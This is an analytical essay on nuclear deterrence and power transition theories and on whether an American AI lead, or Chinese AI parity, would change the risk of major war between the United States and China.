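# Nuclear deterrence, AI parity and the risk of war between the United States and China

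## Power parity, preponderance and the second strike

Scholars of international relations have long disputed whether two rival states are more likely to go to war when they are about equally strong or when one is far ahead. If equality is more dangerous, a leading state has good reason to keep its lead, but if inequality is more dangerous, a rival that catches up makes war less likely. The dispute began before anyone had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them and are now competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), so the question now extends to whether an American lead in AI would make war between them more or less likely, and whether it would matter if that lead disappeared.

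### Two older answers

Balance-of-power theorists hold that equal power between states keeps the peace. They argue that a state attacks when it expects to win without unbearable losses, and that such a victory is harder to expect against a rival of similar strength. British governments acted on this reasoning for about two centuries, siding against whichever state seemed about to dominate continental Europe, most famously Napoleon's France.

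The political scientist A. F. K. Organski took the opposite view in his textbook *World Politics* (1958). A University of Hawaii summary of his power transition theory describes a hierarchy with one dominant state at the top and the great powers, its potential rivals, below. A state's rank depends on its population, productivity and political capacity, meaning how coherent and stable it is. The dominant state has little reason to fight over the existing order because it did the most to shape it, and weak states that dislike the order can't change it. War becomes a danger when a dissatisfied challenger grows to roughly match the dominant state, because then both can hope to win.

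Germany's rise against Britain before 1914 is the standard example, and it also helps explain why the dispute has lasted. A balance-of-power theorist can attribute Germany's attack in August 1914 to expected advantage rather than equality, because its generals thought they could beat France before Russia had mobilised.

Power parity means that two rivals have roughly equal overall power, whatever the size of their nuclear arsenals. Britain and Germany were close to parity in 1914. Preponderance means that one state is so much stronger that its rival cannot expect to win a war, as with the United States against Iraq in 1991. A major war is one in which great powers fight each other directly with large forces, as they did in both world wars. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a large war but not a major one in this sense, because Ukraine is not a great power.

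Organski and his opponents disagree about which distribution of power tempts a state to attack, but they agree that the temptation comes from the prospect of winning. Nuclear weapons make victory doubtful for strong and weak states alike, provided the victim of an attack can still hit back, which is harder to ensure than it sounds.

### Striking first and striking second

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) attacked the common belief that two nuclear-armed states automatically deter each other. Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He complained that after the Soviet launch of Sputnik, American policy had treated deterrence as a matter of matching Soviet bombers and rockets. A single outdated bomb can destroy many modern aircraft if it reaches them on the ground. Deterrence depends on the ability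 to strike back after such an attack, which a state can lack even if it matches its rival weapon for weapon.

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear exchange, normally aimed at destroying the victim's nuclear weapons before they can be used. A second strike is the victim's retaliation with the weapons that survive. A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Britain, for example, keeps its whole nuclear force on submarines, so a submarine on patrol could still fire even if an attacker destroyed every base in the country.

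The journalist Richard Rovere had written that even if the Soviets had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten old bombers, aggression would be madness. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the bombs would reach their targets. Even with the bombers spread over ten sites in very strong shelters, he put the chance of any one of them surviving the Soviet attack at about one in a million.

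He then listed six requirements for a retaliatory force. In peacetime, it has to operate at a tolerable cost and without accidents. In war, it has to survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defences and destroy a target that the enemy may have sheltered or evacuated. A weapon that fails at any one of these does not count, however large the inventory is.

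Suppose a state has *n* weapons and each has the same chance *p* of clearing every wartime hurdle. If the weapons succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a hypothetical example, twenty weapons with a one-in-ten chance each give about 88 per cent, while six hundred with a one-in-a-thousand chance each give only about 45 per cent. But the weapons may not fail independently. If an enemy cuts the communications link through which every launch order passes, or finds a way to track every launcher at once, *p* falls for the whole force together and a large *n* is little help.

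A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. An American nuclear strike on a Chinese missile silo would be one example, but conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. *The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge 2021), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes how an ordinary naval campaign could do this. China uses the same shore-based radio transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear-missile submarines. The United States would very likely want to disable those transmitters in a conventional war, which would leave Chinese leaders unable to send orders to the sea-based part of their nuclear deterrent.

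Two rivals that both have a second-strike capability are mutually vulnerable, a condition also called mutual assured destruction. Talmadge defined it as a situation in which neither side has a meaningful way to avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, no matter who strikes first. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this situation for the later part of the Cold War. Its opposite is nuclear primacy, where one side could destroy or intercept its rival's forces so completely that it no longer fears retaliation.

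According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, mutual vulnerability makes major war irrational, so relative power loses most of its importance. In *The Nuclear Revolution*, a survey of the debate, US Air Force officer Porter traces the theory to the political scientists Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz. Their critics Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that nuclear-armed states still compete for arms and allies much as earlier great powers did.

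### Equal power, equal arsenals and the ability to retaliate

People in this debate use "parity" too loosely. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes President Trump telling American generals and admirals on 30 September 2025 that the Chinese would "be equal" in nuclear weapons in five years. That kind of equality is nuclear parity, meaning that the two countries have roughly the same number of warheads. It differs from both equal national power and each side's ability to retaliate.

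Russia and the United States show that two countries can be far from equal in national power and still each be able to devastate the other after absorbing an attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace estimated on the podcast 80,000 Hours that the American economy is around fifteen times the size of Russia's, and he judged American conventional forces far superior too. Yet the two nuclear stockpiles are of similar size. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, put Russia's at perhaps 4,400 warheads, and The Washington Times (2026) reported an estimate of about 3,700 for the United States.

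The pattern is nearly reversed with China. China has about four times the American population, and its economy is smaller than the American one at market exchange rates but larger after adjustment for prices. By Organski's measures the two countries are somewhere near power parity, though how near depends on the measure. China has far fewer warheads, however. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it has about 620, so the American stockpile is roughly six times as large. The gap in deployed warheads is wider, about 1,700 against perhaps 34, because China stores nearly all of its warheads separately from its missiles. Which country is ahead also depends on what is counted, because Kristensen and Korda estimated that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States does.

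Deterrence depends on whether China can retaliate despite being outnumbered six to one. China has worked for decades towards a credible second strike, to secure a relationship of mutual vulnerability with the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The Australian strategist Hugh White thinks it achieved this some time ago. In *To Reassure U.S. Allies in Asia, Admit Mutual Vulnerability With China*, White (2018) argued that if an American president thought a war over Taiwan might kill half a million Americans, that loss would be no smaller because ten times as many Chinese could die. White granted that the two countries are not equally vulnerable, and that the larger arsenal could give Washington an edge in a crisis if both sides cared equally about the outcome. He doubted that they do, because China, unlike the United States, is in East Asia.

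CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, disputes that the condition holds, concluding that the United States and China are not yet mutually vulnerable. In its simulation, American nuclear weapons destroy all of China's present missile silos. Mobile missiles survive better, but mostly when China has already dispersed them in a crisis. Even a considerably larger Chinese force on high alert in the 2030s would keep at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. The analysis also says that 30 such warheads would devastate American cities, and warns that trying to exploit the American advantage would be dangerous.

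Much of this disagreement is about how much certainty deterrence needs. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, modelled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it "far from assured" in all three cases. Wu concluded that China sets itself a very low bar and is satisfied if a retaliatory strike might happen. If an attacker needs near-certainty of complete success before it will risk its cities, Wu's finding is compatible with White's. On present evidence, the fairest description is probably that neither Beijing nor Washington can be sure whether China could retaliate. A state can therefore pose a serious threat of retaliation without anything close to nuclear parity, though China's threat is stronger when its missiles are dispersed and on alert than in an ordinary week.

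### Two routes for AI

AI could add to the power that states can use below the level of nuclear war, or it could threaten their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

Usable power is the more familiar idea. Better intelligence analysis, more capable drones, faster repair and supply, stronger cyber operations and, in the longer run, a more productive economy would make a state stronger in a conventional war. The Hoover Institution points out that two nuclear powers could fight such a war if both were determined not to be the first to escalate. An AI lead would count in that war much as a lead in aircraft or munitions would, but the threat of nuclear retaliation would still limit what the winner could demand. Winter-Levy argues that a state which presses a nuclear-armed rival over its territory or the survival of its regime risks nuclear escalation, and that even very large economic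 and military advantages from AI do not remove that risk so long as deterrence holds.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who wrote with Winter-Levy on the subject, told 80,000 Hours that a state could undermine a rival's second strike by destroying the whole arsenal in one blow, disabling the networks that carry launch orders, or building missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Each corresponds to one of Wohlstetter's hurdles: surviving the attack, communicating the decision and penetrating the defences. If AI let a state do any of these with high confidence, relative power would matter again as it did before 1945, and possibly more, since the side with the advantage could threaten its rival with nuclear weapons and fear little in return.

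Nuclear-armed states keep their use of AI in nuclear command systems largely secret. Kristensen and Korda wrote that analysts assume it serves mainly in support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not in targeting or launch decisions. If they are right, AI is less likely to cause an accidental launch, but this has little bearing on whether a state could use AI to find another state's missiles.

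The two routes can also overlap. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and Talmadge writes that crews can reportedly swap one for the other quickly. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would want to destroy DF-26 launchers because they threaten its ships and bases. It would see an AI system that found those launchers faster as a tool of conventional war, but the system would also help destroy part of China's nuclear force. Chinese leaders would have to guess whether Washington intended to weaken their conventional forces or their nuclear ones.

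### How a rival reaches AI parity

A state has an AI lead, in the sense that matters for war, when it can put more AI capability to military use than its rival can. Two states are at AI parity when neither has such a lead. A state whose laboratories are a year ahead may have no military lead if its armed forces take three years to adopt new systems.

A rival can close the gap by training its own systems with its own chips, engineers and data. It can also wait for diffusion, the ordinary spread of knowledge through published research, engineers who change jobs and models that developers release for anyone to download. A third way is to steal a model. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and someone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it.

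A rival can reach parity through its own work, diffusion or theft, and these differ in how much warning they give and how long the parity lasts. A rival that catches up by its own work will probably leave signs, such as new data centres, and can also build the next system. Diffusion usually gives a rival what the leader had some time ago. Theft can close the gap suddenly, and the leader may go on believing that it is ahead, which could be dangerous in a crisis. But a thief gets only one model, and still needs computers to run it at scale, people who can adapt it to military work, and a way to keep up when the leader trains a better one.

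The atomic bomb is a partial precedent for the theft of an AI model. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the American plutonium design to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. But the Soviet Union still had to build the reactors that made the plutonium. A stolen model file already contains the results of much of the expensive work, so the comparison probably understates how much a theft could deliver at once.

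Knowing that one country leads in AI, or that the other has caught up, is not enough to judge the risk of war. How a change in relative AI capability affects the chance of major war depends on whether the armed forces have adopted the capability, whether it adds only to conventional strength or also affects the rival's retaliatory force, and what each government believes about both.

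## How secure retaliation weakens the link between power and war

In 1945 and 1946, many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb thought of it as a weapon for aggressors. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, described surprise and terror as part of its nature. Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, answered in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. His essay already contains most of the theory of the nuclear revolution.

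### The argument from Brodie to Waltz

Brodie's argument began with the speed of atomic destruction. Ordinary explosives could also destroy a city, but only through a long campaign, which gave air defences and the battles on land and sea time to affect the result. Atomic bombs could do the same damage in days, so a defence that only reduced the number of attackers was no longer good enough. On 28 August 1944, Britain's best day against the German V-1 flying bomb, its defences shot down 97 of 101 bombs and only four reached London. Brodie observed that Londoners would not have considered this a good record if those four had been atomic bombs.

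In earlier wars, a state could usually protect its own population by defeating its enemy's armed forces, and Avey (2023), in *Just Like Yesterday?*, notes that the devastation of those wars fell particularly on the loser. If the loser can still fire nuclear weapons, defeating its army and navy no longer protects the winner's population. Brodie concluded that an aggressor facing retaliation would suffer far more physical destruction than any defeated country in history, even if it won, and that no such victory would be worth the destruction.

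Brodie thought that a good chance of retaliation, or even a belief that there was a good chance, was enough to deter an attack. He was in effect reasoning about expected loss, which is how bad an outcome is multiplied by how likely it is. When the outcome is the destruction of a country's major cities, even a small probability makes the expected loss greater than the value of most political prizes.

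Extra warheads add little to the threat of retaliation, because a country has only so many large cities and the hundredth bomb to land destroys much less than the tenth. A larger arsenal also doesn't protect its owner from a smaller one, unless the owner can use the extra weapons to destroy its rival's before launch. Brodie wrote that it would make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than its opponent. But he thought a power with much better aircraft or rockets could gain an enormous lead in using the bomb effectively, at least until its rivals caught up. He wanted the United States to guarantee its own ability to retaliate before it did anything else.

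Kenneth Waltz took the argument furthest, although his *Theory of International Politics* (1979) had explained war and peace between great powers by the distribution of power among them. By that theory, the superpowers had avoided war mainly because there were only two of them and they were closely matched, and nuclear weapons were a secondary cause. According to an essay published by E-International Relations, Waltz soon changed his mind. He came to hold that once two states have second-strike forces, comparing the size of those forces is meaningless, because the slightest chance of one or a few weapons landing on its homeland will deter a state. On this view, full-scale war between them is extremely unlikely, whatever the distribution of power. The essay objects that his later view leaves his 1979 theory with little to explain.

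Robert Jervis argued that if superior forces cannot bring victory, the outcome of a dispute depends on which side cares more, which he thought usually favours the side defending the status quo. Challengers should therefore learn that they rarely gain by starting a crisis. Porter lists two further implications of Jervis's argument: crises will be rare and mostly about peripheral interests, and the military balance will be a poor guide to who gets their way. Late in the Cold War, Jervis pointed out in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* that the superpowers had gone more than a quarter of a century without a severe crisis, unless one counted 1973.

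Avey sets out the theory's further implications for peacetime. Arms races should fade, because an advantage in weapons no longer brings victory. Allies and strategic territory should be worth less. Agreements should be easier to reach, since it matters little if the other side gains slightly more. And a state in relative decline should feel less need to attack while it still can, because its rival cannot turn faster growth into a winning military advantage. If this last prediction is right, an American government could watch China close a gap in AI without being tempted to attack first.

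A government that answered a conventional attack with nuclear weapons would invite its own destruction. A threat to do so is therefore hard to believe, and an attacker might think a purely conventional war was safe. President Eisenhower's National Security Council discussed this idea in May 1958. Deng Xiaoping once warned that conventional war remained possible because perhaps nobody would dare to use nuclear weapons.

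Defenders of the theory reply that leaders cannot be sure of controlling such a war. Avey calls this danger inadvertent escalation, meaning nuclear use that senior leaders did not intend or would not have ordered without some misperception. In a crisis, forces go on alert, move warheads out of storage and follow procedures that political leaders barely know. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane accidentally flew into Soviet territory, to President Kennedy's dismay. Jervis argued that mutual second-strike capability does not make limited wars safe, because escalation can happen even when nobody wants it.

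### The Intriligator–Brito diagram

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito put the theory into a mathematical model of a missile war between two countries. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), they found that both arms races and disarmament can lead to either peace or war, depending on where the two arsenals start and finish.

Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, explain the model with a graph. One axis measures the damage country A can inflict on country B, and the other measures the damage B can inflict on A. Each country has a level of expected damage above which it will not start a war, and a lower level below which it still regards war as an option. In the corner where both can inflict only a little damage, neither can deter the other and each has reason to strike first. Where only A can inflict unacceptable damage, A deters B, but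 only A's restraint keeps A from attacking. Where both can inflict unacceptable damage, the graph has a wedge-shaped region called the cone of stable mutual deterrence.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the cone arises. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to inflict unacceptable damage, and each missile the attacker fires destroys on average a fraction *f* of a missile on the ground. A can deter B if A has at least 100 + *f* × (B's missiles), and B can deter A if B has at least 100 + *f* × (A's missiles). With *f* at one half, both conditions first hold when each side has 200 missiles. Above that level the arsenals can be unequal. If A has 400, B needs 300 to deter A. If B's missiles are so hard to find that A's *f* is only 0.05, B needs just 120. A state whose missiles are more likely to survive an attack can therefore fall further behind and still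 deter.

A country can leave the cone even if it keeps all its missiles. Suppose each side has 300. If *f* is one half, each needs 250 to deter the other, so both are safely inside the cone. If better accuracy or tracking raises *f* to 0.8, each needs 340 and neither can deter the other. If *f* reaches 1, no number of missiles lets both sides deter, because every missile one side adds requires the other to add at least one more. Intriligator and Brito found that a race in the quality of weapons can make crises less stable.

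Kugler and Zagare describe how missile defence can end mutual deterrence. If one country builds an effective shield, its rival can no longer deter it, and the two must go through a period of instability before they can restore mutual deterrence. In the invented example, with *f* back at one half, a shield that stops half of the missiles fired at A raises the number of surviving missiles B needs from 100 to 200. B then needs 350 missiles in total instead of 250 and has only 300, so it can no longer deter A, while A can still deter B. If both countries build effective shields, neither can threaten unacceptable nuclear damage, and a massive conventional war becomes more likely. In the model, a country therefore has a reason to own more weapons than retaliation requires, since a surplus keeps it inside the cone if its rival makes a technical breakthrough.

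The model fits history less well. Intriligator and Brito dated the superpowers' arrival in the cone to around 1974, after they had passed through regions where war should have been tempting. They suggested that the United States was content with the status quo and preferred not to attack even when nothing deterred it. Kugler and Zagare find this hard to extend to the Soviet Union, which did not attack China's young nuclear force although the two were bitter rivals. They say the best explanation left to the model is luck. Even a very small chance of retaliation may also be enough to deter, as Brodie thought, in which case the cone is wider than the model implies.

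### How much a better chance of winning changes

A simple formula, again with invented numbers, shows why the theory gives relative power so little weight. Let *V* be the value of what a state hopes to gain from a war, *p* its chance of winning and *c* the cost of the conventional fighting. Let *D* be the damage from full nuclear retaliation, *s* the share of that damage the rival could still inflict after the attacker had done everything it could to prevent it, and *e* the chance that the war escalates that far. A state that weighs only these things attacks if

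*pV* − *c* > *e* · *s* · *D*

Suppose that *V* is 100, *c* is 20 and *D* is 10,000, so the harm from full retaliation is a hundred times the value of the prize. The rival's force is intact, so *s* is 1. If the attacker has an even chance of winning (*p* is 0.5), its expected gain is 50 − 20 = 30, and war is worth it only if the chance of escalation is below 30/10,000, or 0.3 per cent. If the attacker becomes much stronger and *p* rises to 0.9, the expected gain rises to 70 and the tolerable chance of escalation to 0.7 per cent. Even certain victory at no conventional cost would raise it only to 1 per cent.

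The table gives the highest chance of escalation at which attacking still pays, for different values of *s*.

| Share of retaliation that survives (*s*) | Even chance of winning (*p* = 0.5) | Strong chance of winning (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.001 | Attack pays even if escalation is certain | Attack pays even if escalation is certain |

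In every row but the last, the stronger attacker can tolerate a little more than twice the risk. When *s* is 1, an evenly matched attacker and a dominant one still face much the same choice, because no government can estimate the danger of nuclear escalation finely enough to tell 0.3 per cent from 0.7 per cent. When *s* is 0.01, a leader who put the danger at 50 per cent would attack with the strong chance of winning but not with the even one. AI that only added to conventional strength would raise *p* or lower *c*, while AI that threatened the rival's ability to retaliate would lower *s*.

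The result depends heavily on the stake. If *V* is 5,000, increasing *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the tolerable chance of escalation from about 25 to about 45 per cent, even when the retaliatory force is intact. A stake that high might be realistic for rulers who expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, unless they fight. The theory assumes that states never fight over anything close in value to their own cities. That assumption is reasonable for most disputes but less clearly so for Taiwan, if China's leaders believe their hold on power depends on it.

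The formula also treats some quantities as independent when they would move together in a real war. A state that is losing badly has more reason to use nuclear weapons, so a higher *p* may bring a higher *e*. Attacks on the rival's launchers lower *s* but may also raise *e*, because the rival must then choose between firing its weapons and losing them. The formula leaves out the rival's decisions. It also sets the value of peace at zero, which excludes the case of a government that expects its position to get worse if it waits. Finally, it assumes that the attacker knows *s*, although Brodie thought that the retaliation a government expects matters more than the retaliation that would actually follow.

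The value of *s* is the share of the force's potential harm that remains, not the share of warheads that survive. If 1 per cent of a force of 600 got through, those six warheads could destroy six large cities, which is far more than 1 per cent of the harm that the whole force could do. An attacker would therefore have to stop more than 99 per cent of the warheads to lower *s* to 0.01.

### Why the competition continued

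Nuclear-armed states kept racing for arms after they had secure retaliation, which is puzzling if secure retaliation makes extra military power useless. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) is about this puzzle. The review of the book in Providence (2020) presents it as the question of why a country still spends so much on security if the threat of nuclear reprisal guarantees it. Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) examines the same puzzle using declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations.

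Lieber and Press think the theory wrongly treats mutual vulnerability as easy to reach and permanent. In their view, a retaliatory force has to be able to survive any disarming strike an enemy could conceivably mount. That is hard, and they had already argued in a 2017 study of counterforce that it gets harder as the enemy's sensors and missiles improve. In the formula, *s* changes over time, and a state has to work to keep it high.

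Lieber and Press also argue that a small arsenal can be a liability. In the 1950s the Soviet arsenal made an American attack in peacetime less likely. But if war had started, the United States would have had a motive and an opportunity to destroy the arsenal, and the Soviet Union would have suffered far more damage. A state that fears losing a conventional war may also plan to use a few nuclear weapons to stop it, which they say requires a larger and more varied arsenal than retaliation alone.

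Green agrees that the survivability of nuclear forces rose and fell during the Cold War, and he adds reasons to compete that hold even if nobody can win a nuclear war. A state that produces military power more efficiently than its rival can make the rival divert resources or give up contesting some region. It can also reassure allies who doubt that it would risk its own cities for theirs. The United States was better at quality and the Soviet Union at quantity, and Green finds that American governments tried to limit numbers in the strategic arms talks while protecting their lead in quality. He also argues that some leaders may not have accepted that nuclear war was unwinnable, or may have doubted that their opponents accepted it.

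Green and other critics also question Jervis's claim that the defender of the status quo has an advantage, because rivals often disagree about what the status quo is. Beijing, for example, regards Taiwan as already part of China, while Washington would see an attempt to take the island by force as an attack on the existing order. Each could believe that it was the defender and that the other side would therefore back down.

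Another anomaly is American opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?* points out that American leaders spent decades trying to prevent it, although the theory implied that new nuclear powers would become cautious. The historian Francis Gavin, another of the critics Avey reviews, says they did so because other countries' nuclear weapons limit what the United States can do in the world. His explanation counts against the claim that states can stop competing, but it assumes that nuclear weapons deter much stronger opponents.

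### Irrational war and continuing rivalry

Many supporters have answered that the theory was always advice about how governments should behave under mutual vulnerability. They blame departures from it on military bureaucracies or outdated thinking. The critics reject this because they think states had sound strategic reasons to compete. Avey adds that the advice rested on a claim about strategic reality. If so, the decades in which both superpowers acted as though that claim were false should count as some evidence against it.

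d'Ambruoso (2021), in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, defends the theory as an explanation of behaviour too. Retelling Jervis, d'Ambruoso argues that when two powers are about equally secure and that balance is unlikely to tip, ideas and symbols make up much of what is left, and officials fight their wars in their heads. A government might then build missiles mainly to look resolute. This could account for some of the racing. It fits less well with the American effort to overcome the Soviet deterrent, which Avey says continued into the late Cold War.

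The United States may also be an unusual case, and the critics draw much of their evidence from its behaviour. No other country has offered nuclear protection to so many allies or worked so hard to stop other states getting the bomb. British and French policy has come closer to what the theory expects, in Avey's judgement, and China for decades kept a small force meant to retaliate.

Much of the dispute comes from conflating the claim that mutual vulnerability makes major war irrational with the claim that it ends competition. Avey finds that all five critics whose books he reviews (Lieber, Press, Green, Gavin and Mark Bell) accept that major war between nuclear-armed states has become less likely. Their evidence is mostly about competition, and it makes it very hard to argue that mutual vulnerability ends it.

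The claim about war can hold even if arms competition continues. In the formula, war can be a terrible bet while *s* is 1, and both states can still have good reason to spend heavily on keeping their own retaliation secure and weakening the rival's. But this makes the theory harder to test. If it is compatible with both racing and relaxation, peacetime behaviour is weak evidence for or against it, and the main evidence left is the absence of major war. That absence has other possible explanations, and statistical tests of whether nuclear weapons account for it give mixed results.

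Avey thinks that, given their own arguments, the critics accept too easily that nuclear weapons keep the peace. If technology can let one side escape from mutual vulnerability, war could become rational again. He finds a partial answer in the risk of inadvertent escalation. A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive will disperse them and put them on alert in a crisis, which makes accidents more likely. Leaders on both sides who see this have a reason to draw back. Green objects that if escalation results from a loss of rational control, the same irrationality could make deterrence fail in peacetime. Avey replies that the danger is low in ordinary times and rises as war approaches, when leaders learn what their own forces are doing.

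This restraint depends on leaders believing they might lose control. Avey concludes that war becomes more likely if nuclear use is controllable, or if leaders merely think it is. A government that trusted better command systems to keep a war limited might be more willing to start one, even if both sides' retaliatory forces remained as secure as before.

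## Why power transition theorists say nuclear weapons change little

Organski argued in 1958 that rivals are most likely to fight when they are about equal in power, and he did not think nuclear weapons had changed this. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and the political scientist Jacek Kugler traced major wars to uneven growth between the dominant nation and its challenger, and asked whether the rules of conflict had stayed the same in the nuclear era. Kugler kept arguing for another decade that they had. If he was right, a secure ability to retaliate protects the great powers much less than Brodie and Waltz believed, and a China that catches up with the United States is dangerous for much the same reason that imperial Germany was.

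### The five stages

Kugler and Zagare follow a dominant state and a rising challenger through five stages, from when the first state is dominant to when the challenger is. They call a threat capable if carrying it out would leave the other side worse off, and credible if the state making it would rather carry it out than give way. The last column of the table gives the prediction of what they call classical deterrence theory, the line of thought from Brodie to the Intriligator–Brito model.

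| Stage | Who can threaten | Who resists | Predicted outcome | Classical deterrence theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preponderance | Only the dominant state | Nobody; the challenger yields | No major war | Agrees |
| Pre-parity | Both can do harm, but only the dominant state's threat is credible | The challenger resists large demands but does not attack | Stable | Dangerous, because nothing deters the stronger state |
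| Parity | Both, credibly | Both | Either mutual deterrence or major war | Peace, if both can retaliate |
| Post-parity | Both can do harm, but only the challenger's threat is credible | The former dominant state may resist | The challenger attacks, and major war is likely | Peace, if both can still retaliate |
| Reversed preponderance | Only the former challenger | Nobody; the former dominant state yields | No major war | Agrees |

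The theories disagree about all three middle stages. Before parity, classical theorists worry that the stronger state might attack, because it could still do so with bearable losses and may soon lose the chance. Kugler and Zagare do not, because the stronger state built the existing order and benefits from it. Kugler and Zagare worry about the challenger after parity, when it has both the strength and the wish to change that order. A classical theorist would see little difference between parity and post-parity, since a small lead does not stop the other side from retaliating.

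Organski changed his mind about when a challenger would attack. In 1958 he thought an impatient challenger might attack before it had caught up. *The War Ledger* reported that every historical challenge had come only after the challenger had overtaken the dominant state. Organski and Kugler explained this by saying that a challenger facing the dominant state and its allies does better to wait.

The meaning of "parity" is less clear once both sides have nuclear weapons. Organski measured national power as a whole, whereas Kugler and Zagare tentatively define the stages by what would happen in a nuclear war. A preponderant state has little retaliation to fear, and a superior one could prevail but only with significant losses. Two states are at parity when each can destroy the other, so Kugler and Zagare use the term to mean mutual vulnerability rather than equal national power.

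The United States and China are somewhere near parity in overall power. In nuclear forces they may still be in the pre-parity stage, if the United States could win a nuclear war but would lose several cities. Kugler and Zagare regard pre-parity as stable and parity as dangerous, so their theory's prediction depends heavily on which definition of parity applies. The historical wars behind the theory all concern national power.

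### When parity leads to war

Kugler and Zagare model a crisis as a game in which each government can challenge the status quo or leave it alone. At parity, both governments rank the four possible outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: winning without a fight, the status quo, open conflict, and giving way. Kugler and Zagare do not claim that parity always brings war.

A government that looked only one move ahead would challenge the status quo, because it does better by challenging whatever its rival does. But if both challenge, they end up in a conflict that both like less than the status quo. In Kugler and Zagare's model, governments look several moves ahead. Each sees that its rival would resist a challenge, so neither challenges. Two equally strong governments can therefore keep the peace even if both dislike the status quo, provided each judges the other's strength correctly.

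Kugler and Zagare argue that war at parity starts when a leader misjudges the balance of power. They assume that a risk-acceptant leader, meaning one unusually willing to gamble, exaggerates his own country's strength. He thinks his country has already pulled ahead and expects the rival to concede. The rival does concede if its leaders are cautious enough, but it fights if they see the situation accurately or are risk-acceptant themselves. A risk-acceptant leader who is satisfied with the existing order does not start a confrontation. War at parity therefore requires a dissatisfied state whose leader will take the risk and an opponent who will not back down. Kugler and Zagare think this combination is rare because most leaders of major powers avoid enormous risks.

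The power transition theorists' model is closer to classical deterrence theory than their conclusions suggest. In it, equal power is dangerous only when a government makes a mistake. Defenders of the nuclear revolution can accept that leaders make mistakes, but they would question whether a leader is as likely to overrate his chances when he could lose his own cities as when he could lose an army.

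The model also assumes that, at parity, each side prefers open conflict to giving way. That was plausible in 1914, but many governments would rather lose a disputed territory than fight a nuclear war. Because the game uses only rankings of outcomes, a war that kills ten thousand people and one that kills a hundred million can have the same rank.

### Marginal gains and absolute losses

Kugler and Zagare state the underlying premise, that nuclear weapons have magnified the consequences of war without changing how leaders decide whether to fight. On this view, leaders compare what they would gain or lose by fighting with what they would gain or lose by not fighting, whether the absolute losses would be limited or massive. Brodie and his successors think that once the absolute losses are high enough, the comparison hardly matters.

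Some invented numbers show what the premise requires. Suppose a challenger must choose between a compromise worth −40 to it and a war in which it has an even chance of gaining or losing 100. The war is worth 0 on average, so the challenger fights. Now suppose the war would also bring nuclear damage of 1,000, whoever wins. The war is now worth −1,000 on average, and the compromise is still worth −40. A leader who weighs marginal gains compares these two values and accepts the compromise.

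Comparing marginal gains, then, does not by itself make absolute losses irrelevant. Leaders could disregard the damage from nuclear war if they were confident that the war would stay conventional. They could also disregard it if they thought nuclear war was coming anyway, because they would expect the damage whether they attacked or waited, leaving only the advantage of going first. Or they might care only about their power relative to the rival's, which equal devastation on both sides would leave unchanged. Kugler and Zagare's description of leaders as "net power maximizers" suggests something like this last possibility. It is the hardest to believe, since few rulers would regard the ruin of their own country as neutral because the enemy's was ruined too. Confidence that a war will stay limited and fear that the other side is about to strike are much easier to imagine in a real crisis.

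If instead some losses are so great that no gain could make up for them, a leader would reject any war with an appreciable chance of causing them, whoever was likely to win. It would make no difference whether the challenger had 90 or 110 per cent of its rival's power, or how much it resented the existing order. Parity and post-parity would be about as peaceful as preponderance, and the five stages would describe only wars in which leaders expected smaller losses.

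But governments have entered serious crises between nuclear powers even though any such crisis carries some risk of nuclear war. Leaders must therefore be willing to ignore a small enough chance of catastrophe, and a leader who thinks the danger is that small will weigh marginal gains again. So the two schools disagree mainly about how small the chance of nuclear retaliation must be before leaders ignore it, and nothing in the five-stage model settles that question.

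The disagreement leads to opposite advice about the spread of nuclear weapons. If the fear of immense losses keeps the peace, some further spread could stabilise regional rivalries, as Waltz argued. Kugler and Zagare conclude that each new nuclear state that reaches parity with a rival adds another pair of states that might fight.

### What the historical evidence supports

The main evidence for the theory comes from before 1945. Organski and Kugler found that conflicts on the scale of the two world wars occurred only around power transitions, but that only about half of the recorded transitions among major powers led to a major war. Kugler and Zagare interpret this to mean that a transition makes such a war possible but not likely in any given case. They also estimate that transition periods took up less than 5 per cent of the previous hundred years, which leaves few cases to learn from.

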